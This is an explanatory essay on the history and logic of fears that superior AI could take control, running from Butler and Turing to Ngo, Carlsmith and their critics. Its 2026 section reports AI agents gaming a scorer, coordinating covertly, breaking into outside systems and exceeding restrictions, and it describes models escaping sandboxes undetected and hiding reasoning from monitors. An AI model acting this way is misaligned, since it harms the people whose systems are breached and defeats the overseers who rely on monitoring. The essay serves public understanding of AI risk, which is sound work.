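# Public fear of superior machine intelligence, and whether humanity can shape the future of AI

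## What is the fear, and where did it begin?

The fear of superior machine intelligence is that people are building machines that will surpass them in ability and then take control of the future. It first appeared in the 1860s, a few years after Charles Darwin published his theory of evolution, and for most of the time since then it was mainly a concern of novelists and a handful of mathematicians. Today it concerns artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that requires thought when people do it, and the heads of the largest AI companies have publicly endorsed a version of it.

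People who say they are afraid of AI may mean different things. Some fear that criminals, armies or governments will use it to build weapons, defraud people or spy on them. Others fear that their employers will replace them with machines. In both cases people still give the orders, and the danger comes from what those people want. The fear that AI itself will gain power over humanity is different, because it would remain even if every owner of an AI system meant well.

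The fear of losing work to machines overlaps with the fear of losing power to them. If AI replaces people throughout the economy, government and culture, people may gradually lose their influence without any machine seizing it, a process that researchers call gradual disempowerment. Taylor and Dorin, in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace both fears to industrial Britain, where the Luddites fought over labour conditions while other observers were uneasy about machines making machines. Benjamin Disraeli, later prime minister, expressed that unease in an 1844 novel.

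### Basic terms

Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains them. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks on its own, for example by running programs or using websites. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

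Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems that matter to their future. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People could in principle lose control without going extinct, to machines that kept them fed and comfortable, and the earliest text on the subject describes this outcome.

A society can shape the future of AI by deciding whether anyone builds a given system, how fast development goes, what purposes the system serves, and who may stop it. It can hold some of these powers without the others. A parliament might settle how hospitals use AI and still have no say in whether a far more capable model appears next year. Access to compute and open-weight models affect all of these powers. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI. It comes mostly from specialised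 chips, and a government can restrict their sale. But some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model, and nobody can reliably recall it afterwards.

### Butler and the country that banned machines

Samuel Butler was a young Englishman working in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863, The Press of Christchurch published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler proposed that machines formed a new kingdom of nature, after the mineral, the vegetable and the animal. He argued that they had developed far faster than any plant or animal, from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, and that usefulness to people determined which machines flourished, much as natural selection does among animals. He wrote that "we are ourselves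 creating our own successors", as engineers kept adding to machines' power of self-regulation, which he expected would in time be to them what intellect had been to humans.

The future Butler predicted was rather mild. People would be to machines what dogs and horses are to people, and machines would treat them kindly because they would still need humans to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. He said this reassurance would hold only until machines could reproduce without human help. In his closing lines, he called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if anyone said this was impossible, that proved human servitude had already begun.

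With that last step, the letter becomes about whether humanity can still choose, as well as what machines may become. The argument is too quick to equate depending on machines with obeying them, since people may refuse to give up machinery simply because they would go hungry without it. But the practical problem he raised remains, because a society may see a technology's danger only after it has organized itself around that technology.

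Butler expanded the letter into part of a satirical novel, *Erewhon* (1872). In it, a traveller finds a country where a professor's book has persuaded everyone that machines will supplant the human race. The inhabitants have destroyed all machinery that had not been in use for more than 271 years, and their law treats any new invention as a case of typhus fever, which they regard as one of the worst crimes. "Machinists" and "anti-machinists" had fought a civil war over the ban that killed about half the population, and the anti-machinists invented new weapons to win it.

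The professor's treatise, which Butler calls *The Book of the Machines*, improves on the letter of 1863. Its writer fears the speed at which machines are turning into something else, rather than any existing machine. He wants people to check that movement "while we can still check it", even if they must destroy machines that he admits are harmless. He expects no matching advance in human powers, and he doubts that it will ever be safe to rely on a machine's moral sense. Taylor and Dorin also point to the role of markets. Buyers and manufacturers put labour and money into better machines because they believe it serves their interest, so machines can gain ground on humanity without having any hostile intention.

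Butler meant very little of this, if his letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872 is to be believed. In it he called the theory "obviously absurd" and said that he had developed it "for mere fun". He wanted to show how easily a clever writer can make an absurdity plausible, and his hidden target was *The Analogy of Religion*, Joseph Butler's 1736 work of Christian apologetics. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he again denied that he had meant to laugh at Darwin, and wrote of "the specious misuse of analogy".

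Not all scholars have taken Butler at his word. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) reads the machine chapters as a satire of Darwin's theory after all, but one that raises a serious question: if life is only complicated mechanism, why should complicated mechanisms not come to life? Butler had a motive to reassure Darwin, a famous man whom reviewers thought he had mocked, so his letter is not disinterested evidence. He also kept returning to the subject. A second newspaper article of the 1860s treated machines as extensions of the human body, and in 1901 he wrote that this line of thought had led him to a theory he believed "quite sound". His interest in machines and life seems to have been real, and his prophecy of machine rule largely a joke. That makes it awkward to cite him as a prophet, because he offered the comparison between machines and species as an example of persuasive bad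 reasoning.

### Čapek and Turing

The idea soon took two forms in fiction. E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) shows people who depend so completely on a global machine that they die when it breaks down. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots revolt against humans. The play also gave English the word "robot", from a Czech term for a forced labourer.

In Čapek's play, a factory makes robots, artificial workers of living material, as cheaper replacements for people. The robots soon do most of the factory's work, including making other robots. Then one of the scientists gives some of them more human feelings, such as pain and irritability, and they come to despise their masters and rise against them. Taylor and Dorin point out that the climax centres on a document, the only copy of the formula for the living material. The besieged humans hold it, and the robots will die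 out without it. The humans' last bargaining chip is therefore Butler's condition for their safety, that machines need people to reproduce. The play also connects the fear about work to the fear about power, because the owners lose command after handing over the labour.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, described how machines might take control without resenting people. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk of about 1951 for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, he assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. Such machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. In another BBC talk, first broadcast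 on 15 May 1951, he said that even if people kept the machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments, humanity would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared the prospect with being overtaken by the pig or the rat, but thought the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, he said, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

Readers disagree about Turing's tone. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, dismissed these passages as "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot heard "gentle mockery" of people who panic about machines, though with a serious edge. Gonçalves, who describes both readings, argues that Turing was satirizing intellectuals who valued the power of thought because it gave them status, and who could lose that status. He shows that Turing made the same case every year from 1947 to 1951, so it is unlikely to have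 been a passing joke. He also shows that in 1950 Turing described the abilities of learning machines as possibilities of the near future "rather than Utopian dreams".

This is good evidence that Turing expected superior machines, but much weaker evidence that he feared them. In 1948 he had called the unwillingness to admit that mankind could have intellectual rivals "purely emotional", and Gonçalves reads him as hoping that machines would spread power more widely. Later writers accepted his forecast without sharing his optimism.

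### Wiener and Good

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common reassurance that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. As a counterexample, he cited programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them.

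Wiener argued that a machine that learns develops strategies its designer does not fully understand, and that it works faster than people do. To prevent a disaster, people must be able to stop the machine and must realize in time that they should. He compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles falls over because the brain gets no reliable signals about the body's position. He warned that if people cannot interrupt a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire" and not a "colorful imitation" of it. For instance, a machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival.

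Wiener's argument does not require a machine more intelligent than people, which makes it broader than Turing's. He thought the brain would long remain superior at some level. His argument is most convincing where action is fast and irreversible, as in war. It is less convincing in his example of a factory that makes so many bottles that it bankrupts its owner, who finds out six months too late, because the owner could have checked the warehouse. Wiener did address greater intelligence, through a comparison with slavery. Owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". He wrote that the catastrophe Butler foresaw came nearer as machines improved.

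I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, gave a reason why the change might be sudden. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good had described this mechanism by 1959, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments. In the famous 1965 version, he called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Technological Singularity*, a later essay on superhuman intelligence, quotes this version at length.

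The difficulty of alignment lies in meeting that proviso, and Good said little there about how anyone would do it. Even if a machine could design a better one, the improvements might not come quickly or continue. He also wrongly thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive in the twentieth century. He still wanted it built, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. A few years before, Good (1962) had written that there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He assumed the machine would be built and asked who would govern it, whereas the people of Butler's imaginary country had asked whether to build such machines at all.

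### From a speculation to a public warning

Philosophers and computer scientists later assembled these pieces into the second species argument, which holds that AI more capable than humans could displace them from control as humans displaced other species. The concern reached front pages in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the chief executives of the frontier developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not specify how AI might cause extinction or what anyone should do to prevent it. Someone who expects terrorists to misuse AI could sign it as readily as someone who expects machines to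 take control, which helps to explain why so many people agreed on it.

As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at frontier developers. It has also solved famous problems in mathematics. Good's loop, in which machines improve machines, has partly begun, though people are still involved.

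## How does the argument from a more capable species work?

The second species argument starts with the power people have over other animals. Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people decide about forests and hunting. People have this power because they plan, communicate, make tools and pass on knowledge much better than gorillas do. If AI came to exceed people in these abilities, people might depend on its choices as gorillas now depend on human ones.

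Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called this the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line by accident, and gorillas had no say in what followed. Russell asks whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who has examined the argument at greater length than almost anyone, calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). In a later essay, he reduces it to the premise that advanced AI would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion that this is scary. He likes this version as an appeal to intuition but says again that its logic has gaps.

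One gap in the argument is that greater intelligence does not always bring control. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. Carlsmith also notes that a single uneducated human would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so human dominance must owe much to accumulated culture and technology. The difference he considers most important is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of the process that produces AI. Critics of the analogy build on this point, but it is reassuring only to the extent that developers know how to use their control to give AI the goals they want.

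### Ngo's four premises

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, named the argument and gave the most careful short statement of it. His *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) replaced the comparison between species with four claims, each building on the ones before it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) He concludes only that there is a significant chance of all four coming true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

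Ngo first claims that people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves. By intelligence he means a general skill at understanding the world, which a system can apply to tasks it wasn't trained for. This skill matters most in work like running a company, where no one can supply millions of practice examples. The brain's physical limits are one reason to expect machines to pass the human level. A brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Engineers can also inspect and change an AI system far more easily than anyone can change a brain. The mathematical results and long software tasks of 2026 make Ngo's claim easier to accept than when he wrote, though skill in mathematics and programming does not guarantee skill in politics or business.

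Next, Ngo argues that these systems will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals. Such an agent would be aware of itself as part of the world, make plans, judge them by their consequences, and care about consequences that are distant in time and space. A chess program, by contrast, aims only to win the game. Ngo gives two reasons to expect such agents. First, many kinds of training reward goal-directed behaviour because it helps with difficult tasks. Second, a goal learned on a small scale may generalise to a larger one, so a system trained to get results within an hour could pursue similar results over years.

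Those goals will by default differ from what people want, because human desires are complex and developers have only crude tools for shaping the goals of AI. They can reward behaviour they like, but several goals may produce the same behaviour during training. Suppose a developer rewards a system whenever its reports satisfy the reader. The system might learn to write accurate reports or to write reports that readers enjoy, and the developer could not tell which until the system had to report something readers would not enjoy.

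Finally, Ngo argues that autonomous AI systems with such goals would gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination.

He is most confident that people will build much more intelligent AI. Assuming for each claim that the earlier ones in the argument are true, he is next most confident that such systems would gain control, then that their goals would differ from ours, and least confident that they would have large-scale goals at all. He concedes that his account of AI goals may rely too heavily on comparisons with humans, but he sees no clear way to avoid them. Humans succeeded because they had a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as intelligence, so anyone predicting what AI will do has to ask what, if anything, will drive it. The argument is therefore least secure about AI's motives, while much public debate is about how intelligent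 AI will become.

### From greater ability to control

Ngo treats the step from ability to control separately because an advantage in knowledge does not by itself give power over others. A modern person knows vastly more science than anyone in the Stone Age did, but Ngo doubts that one modern person, sent back with only that knowledge, could take over the stone-age world. The visitor would have no factories or allies, would need to sleep, and could soon die of an infection.

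Copying would help to do this. It takes about two decades to raise and educate one scientist, but a developer that has trained a model can run as many copies as its compute allows. In the stone-age example, the visitor would arrive with thousands of equally knowledgeable companions. Speed would also help. Carlsmith points out that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while modern chips run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. That ratio doesn't measure how much faster AI thinks, because a single step of its reasoning can take an enormous number of cycles. But a large speed advantage would make it more likely that people notice too late that they ought to stop a machine, a problem Wiener raised in 1960.

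Coordination matters because humans get most of their power from acting in groups. Large groups of people are slow to agree and often work at cross purposes, while copies of one model might more easily divide up work and share what they learn. But the copies would not necessarily act as one. Two copies with separate tasks could compete for the same resources, as people with similar upbringings do.

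Such a group could also take power without robots. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice* in the magazine Nautilus, that history's most destructive rulers gained power by using words to get other people to fight for them. An AI system that could persuade, pay or threaten people could do the same. Ord's argument is meant to show that a takeover is possible, and it provides little evidence about how likely one is. Rulers also had laws, armies and loyalties to draw on, which an AI system would first have to gain.

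Ngo names four conditions that would affect the outcome: how fast AI develops, how well people can understand what it is doing, how tightly they constrain its use, and how well they cooperate politically and economically. If progress is gradual, people have time to respond to early failures. A sudden jump of the kind Good described would leave much less time. All four conditions depend at least partly on human decisions, so one can accept Ngo's other claims without concluding that loss of control is inevitable.

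### Neither hatred nor consciousness

People mostly harm gorillas because they want land, timber or meat, not because they have a grudge against them. In the same way, an AI system could harm people because they were in the way of something else it was pursuing. The modern argument doesn't depend on AI having feelings, unlike Čapek's play, in which the robots revolt after a scientist gives them feelings.

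Ord explains the argument using reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system receives reward for some actions and learns to get more of it. A sufficiently intelligent system that cared only about reward would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could collect no reward afterwards. It would also have reasons to acquire resources and to stop anyone from changing what it was rewarded for. Because people would predictably interfere, it would have a reason to hide these intentions until they could no longer resist. Ord stresses that the argument doesn't depend on the system feeling fear, resentment or an urge to survive. The same reasoning applies to many other goals, because power helps with nearly anything an agent might want to do. However, the argument assumes that the system pursues its goal single-mindedly, and critics doubt that real systems will.

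Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI system with a nuclear accident. The system would work against the people trying to correct it, and might outmatch them, whereas radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up.

Carlsmith doubts that a very intelligent system would come to see that harming people is wrong, as some people hope. If engineers build a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, not persuade it that it ought to win. Similarly, a very intelligent system could learn exactly what people mean by "good" without being motivated to act on it.

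The argument also does not depend on whether AI is conscious. Carlsmith complains that people persistently confuse the capacity to feel with the kind of agency that might kill someone. A system with no inner life could still plan effectively, and a conscious one could be dangerous, as human murderers are. Whether AI can feel matters a great deal for how people ought to treat it, but the answer would not establish whether it is safe.

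### Carlsmith's estimate of 5%

Carlsmith also tried to quantify the risk. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would achieve. He then broke the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true, which let him multiply the probabilities.

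| Claim, assuming that the rows above are true | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
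| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave only 40% to the claim about the difficulty of alignment, although he expected perfect alignment to be very hard. To be safe in this sense, a system only has to avoid seeking power in the situations it actually encounters, and he thought testing would expose many problems before release, unless systems learned to deceive the testers. He gave 65% to the trillion-dollar failure because he expected smaller incidents to come first, so it would happen only if people failed to respond to them properly. He also saw a very big gap between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the disempowerment of everyone.

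The last row contains a moral judgement. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI may turn out to be right, and he does not assume that people have a permanent right to rule over it. He objects to people losing power by accident, before they understand what they are giving up.

Changing one factor changes the total in the same proportion. Raising the probability that alignment is difficult from 40% to 80% doubles the total to about 10%, while lowering the probability that a trillion-dollar failure grows into general disempowerment from 40% to 4% reduces it to about 0.5%. Progress in AI can raise the estimate without any bad news about safety. Someone who is now certain that people can build such systems and have strong incentives to do so, but agrees with Carlsmith about everything else, would replace 65% and 80% with 100% and get just under 10%.

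Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on the figure. When he tried low and high values for the claims, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. People hesitate to give any single claim a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more claims tends to lower the total. They may also fail to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier claims were true. A catastrophe could happen even if one of the six claims were false, so the product is a lower bound, and he would have added a percentage point or two for this. He also noted that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, which might have pushed his estimate up. He recast the argument as three claims and again got about 5%, but admitted that this was a weak check because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

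In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, giving only the new total. He was then working for Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk. He has since moved to Anthropic, a frontier developer, to help design the character of its model Claude, as he announced in November 2025 in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

Other people have reached both similar and very different figures. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, put his own numbers into Carlsmith's framework before looking at Carlsmith's, and got 3%, which he later adjusted to about 4%. He was a little more optimistic about remedies, but called the difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected estimates of catastrophe, including 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher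 Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own range is 10% to 20%, said that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess". Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). It would be a mistake to average these figures because they cover different events and periods.

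### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with methods like today's would almost certainly kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to behave in a certain way does not give it the desire that the trainer had in mind. Engineers grow a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs improve, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot read the resulting goals from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food, yet people invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. They argue that a superintelligence would similarly end up with preferences that nobody intended, almost none of which would be best satisfied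 by a world full of flourishing people, and that it would win any conflict. In their view, engineers could not learn from their mistakes as they do with rockets, because humanity would not survive the first failure with a system able to defeat it.

This view is closer to Carlsmith's than it seems from their numbers. Carlsmith estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2070, and allowed for the possibility that nobody could build such systems by then. Yudkowsky and Soares describe what would follow if somebody built them, and they want an international ban because they think people can still choose not to. But a large disagreement remains. To get a total above 90% from six claims, a person would need to give them more than 98% each on average. Yudkowsky rejects that way of reasoning as the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", a criticism Carlsmith cites in his own list of cautions.

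The disagreement is largely about whether practice on weaker systems helps with stronger ones. Carlsmith expects that testing, early incidents and partial remedies may prevent the worst outcomes, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think a method that works on a system too weak to escape may fail on one strong enough to do so. They are right that developers do not know how to read a model's goals reliably, but it is harder to see how this ignorance can support near certainty that the goals will be lethal. They would answer that very few possible goals are compatible with human survival. That answer is persuasive if training produces goals almost at random, but much less so if it usually produces goals close to what the trainers wanted.

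### What AI agents did in 2026

Until recently, both sides of this dispute argued mostly from thought experiments. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

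The makers of the test had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents began to look for ways to cheat. They believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had reached their answers. When hundreds of agents attacked a company, they seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

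The incident is evidence that AI agents can coordinate. One agent directed much of the effort and sent out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that risked failing their own task to gain information for the group. Together they reached goals that none could have reached alone, as we would expect from the argument from copying. The incident also supports the claim that AI goals can differ from what developers intend, because the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned work and went ahead with it anyway.

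It is much weaker evidence for large-scale goals. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and Wijk and colleagues did not describe a plan to gain lasting power over people. Agents disguised their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, but the instances were small, and Greenblatt (2026), in a separate summary, wrote that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. A narrow goal was still enough to cause an attack on another company, and more capable agents with equally narrow goals might do more damage, but this does not show that their goals will grow.

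The inquiry had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which decided the scope and could remove non-public information from the published report. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, which they described as often unreliable. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale when its models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems in four incidents during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a faulty setup had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and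 found no other case as severe, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Serious cases therefore seem to be rare, at least among those that such a search can detect. But an AI model did the closer reading, and an earlier search had missed one of the four incidents.

In October Anthropic described more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites when they should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data, and exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

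These cases fit the claim that developers cannot yet make AI do only what they intend, but they show no sign of hostility and do not show models seeking power. An impatient employee might also get round a limit to finish a task, and this becomes dangerous mainly when the worker is very capable or the limit protects something important. The incidents count against one hope in Carlsmith's estimate, that testing will safely reveal problems before release, because in several of them the harm occurred during testing. They also gave developers the kind of early warning that he expected. Axios noted in September that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* had judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

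Such warnings are useful only if people can see what AI is doing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures this as "monitorability". AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A common method is to have one AI model check another's actions and read the reasoning it writes as it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that "Alignment is not solved".

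The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Monitoring a model's written reasoning reveals little if the model can do hard work without writing any.

In another experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly one run in six. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

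This bears directly on one of Ngo's conditions for keeping control, that people can understand what AI is doing. It does not show what AI is inclined to do, because the models were following instructions when they tried to escape. AISI also gave no figures for how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. Monitoring still works in many cases. Models struggled to leave specified content out of their written reasoning when that reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, and the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

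## Where does the comparison between AI and a new species fail?

Many critics of the second species argument accept that AI may become more capable than people, but they doubt that we can predict what would happen next from the history of animals. Some of their objections come from biology, and others from the fact that AI is a product that people can decide not to build.

### Intelligence and dominance among animals

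AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki page that sets out the argument and replies to it, argues that more intelligent animals do not generally dominate less intelligent ones. For example, elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not rule them.

In their essay *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues wrote that they knew of no species, apart from humans, that had wiped out a less intelligent one. They gave plants as an example of less intelligent species wiping out more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species disappeared, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

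The second species argument can survive this objection because it relies on what humans did rather than on a rule that covers all animals. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that people and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. The Devonian case is not reassuring either, since it suggests that one form of life can destroy others simply by changing their environment.

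But the objection does reduce the evidence to a single case. We can't tell from one example how often a more capable kind of being displaces others, how large an advantage it needs, or which abilities matter. AI Impacts points out, for example, that a calculator is better at sums than any human without dominating anyone.

### Culture and cooperation

Humans had large brains for hundreds of thousands of years before they built cities. Their power grew mainly because each generation added to the tools and knowledge it inherited, and because large groups learned to work together. Boudry and Friederich also attribute human dominance to collective intelligence. If they are right, a machine could be more intelligent than any person and still be less powerful than humanity as a whole.

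However, developers train AI models on a large share of what people have written, so no model starts out as an isolated mind. Each begins with knowledge that took humans thousands of years to collect. Improvements also spread quickly. Boudry and Friederich note that developers freely borrow from one another's systems, much as bacteria pick up genes from other species, and take this as a sign that AI does not evolve as animals typically do. But borrowing from contemporaries is also a large part of what makes human culture powerful, so anyone who attributes human power to shared knowledge should find AI more formidable for the same reason.

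One limit may be that copies of a model think too much alike. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, has written that individual researchers are becoming more productive while science as a whole is slowing down by most measures. Narayanan argues that AI makes this worse because people who use the same or similar models end up with similar ideas. A thousand copies of one model might likewise produce less new knowledge than a thousand people who had read different books and disagreed with each other.

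Human power also depends on factories, armies, bank accounts and public offices, which a model does not acquire by reading about them. The objection from culture is therefore weak when applied to knowledge, but it is a good reason to ask how AI would get these other sources of power.

### Breeding and natural selection

Animals are often selfish because natural selection favoured ancestors that looked after themselves. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI will become selfish in the same way. He relied on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin had set out for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI seems to meet all three, since systems differ, some succeed more than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. Hendrycks therefore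 expected competition to favour systems that seek power and resist removal.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or did not let them reproduce. Selection tends to produce selfishness when nobody is choosing which animals reproduce, but when someone is, the result depends on what they want.

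Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI thoroughly domesticated so far, because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. Engineers can also redesign a system in one large step, with some idea of what the change will do, whereas animals evolve mostly through small accidental variations.

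Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral", copying itself and competing for resources without human supervision.

Boudry and Friederich's objection works against Hendrycks, but Ngo, Carlsmith and Ord do not rely on natural selection when they argue that AI might seek power. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave aside the argument that power helps with almost any goal. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry calls that argument weak and speculative, and gives the example of chess computers, which have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. This example proves little about AI agents. Boudry and Friederich themselves say in their joint paper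 that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world, and that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that have one.

#### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the question in *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved without anyone designing them, although the programs could not leave the experiment.

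The three researchers think some current work is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks an AI agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests whether the new version is useful. Boudry objects that the system's designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents it picks to modify. He is right that this is still breeding, even if nobody reviews each new agent.

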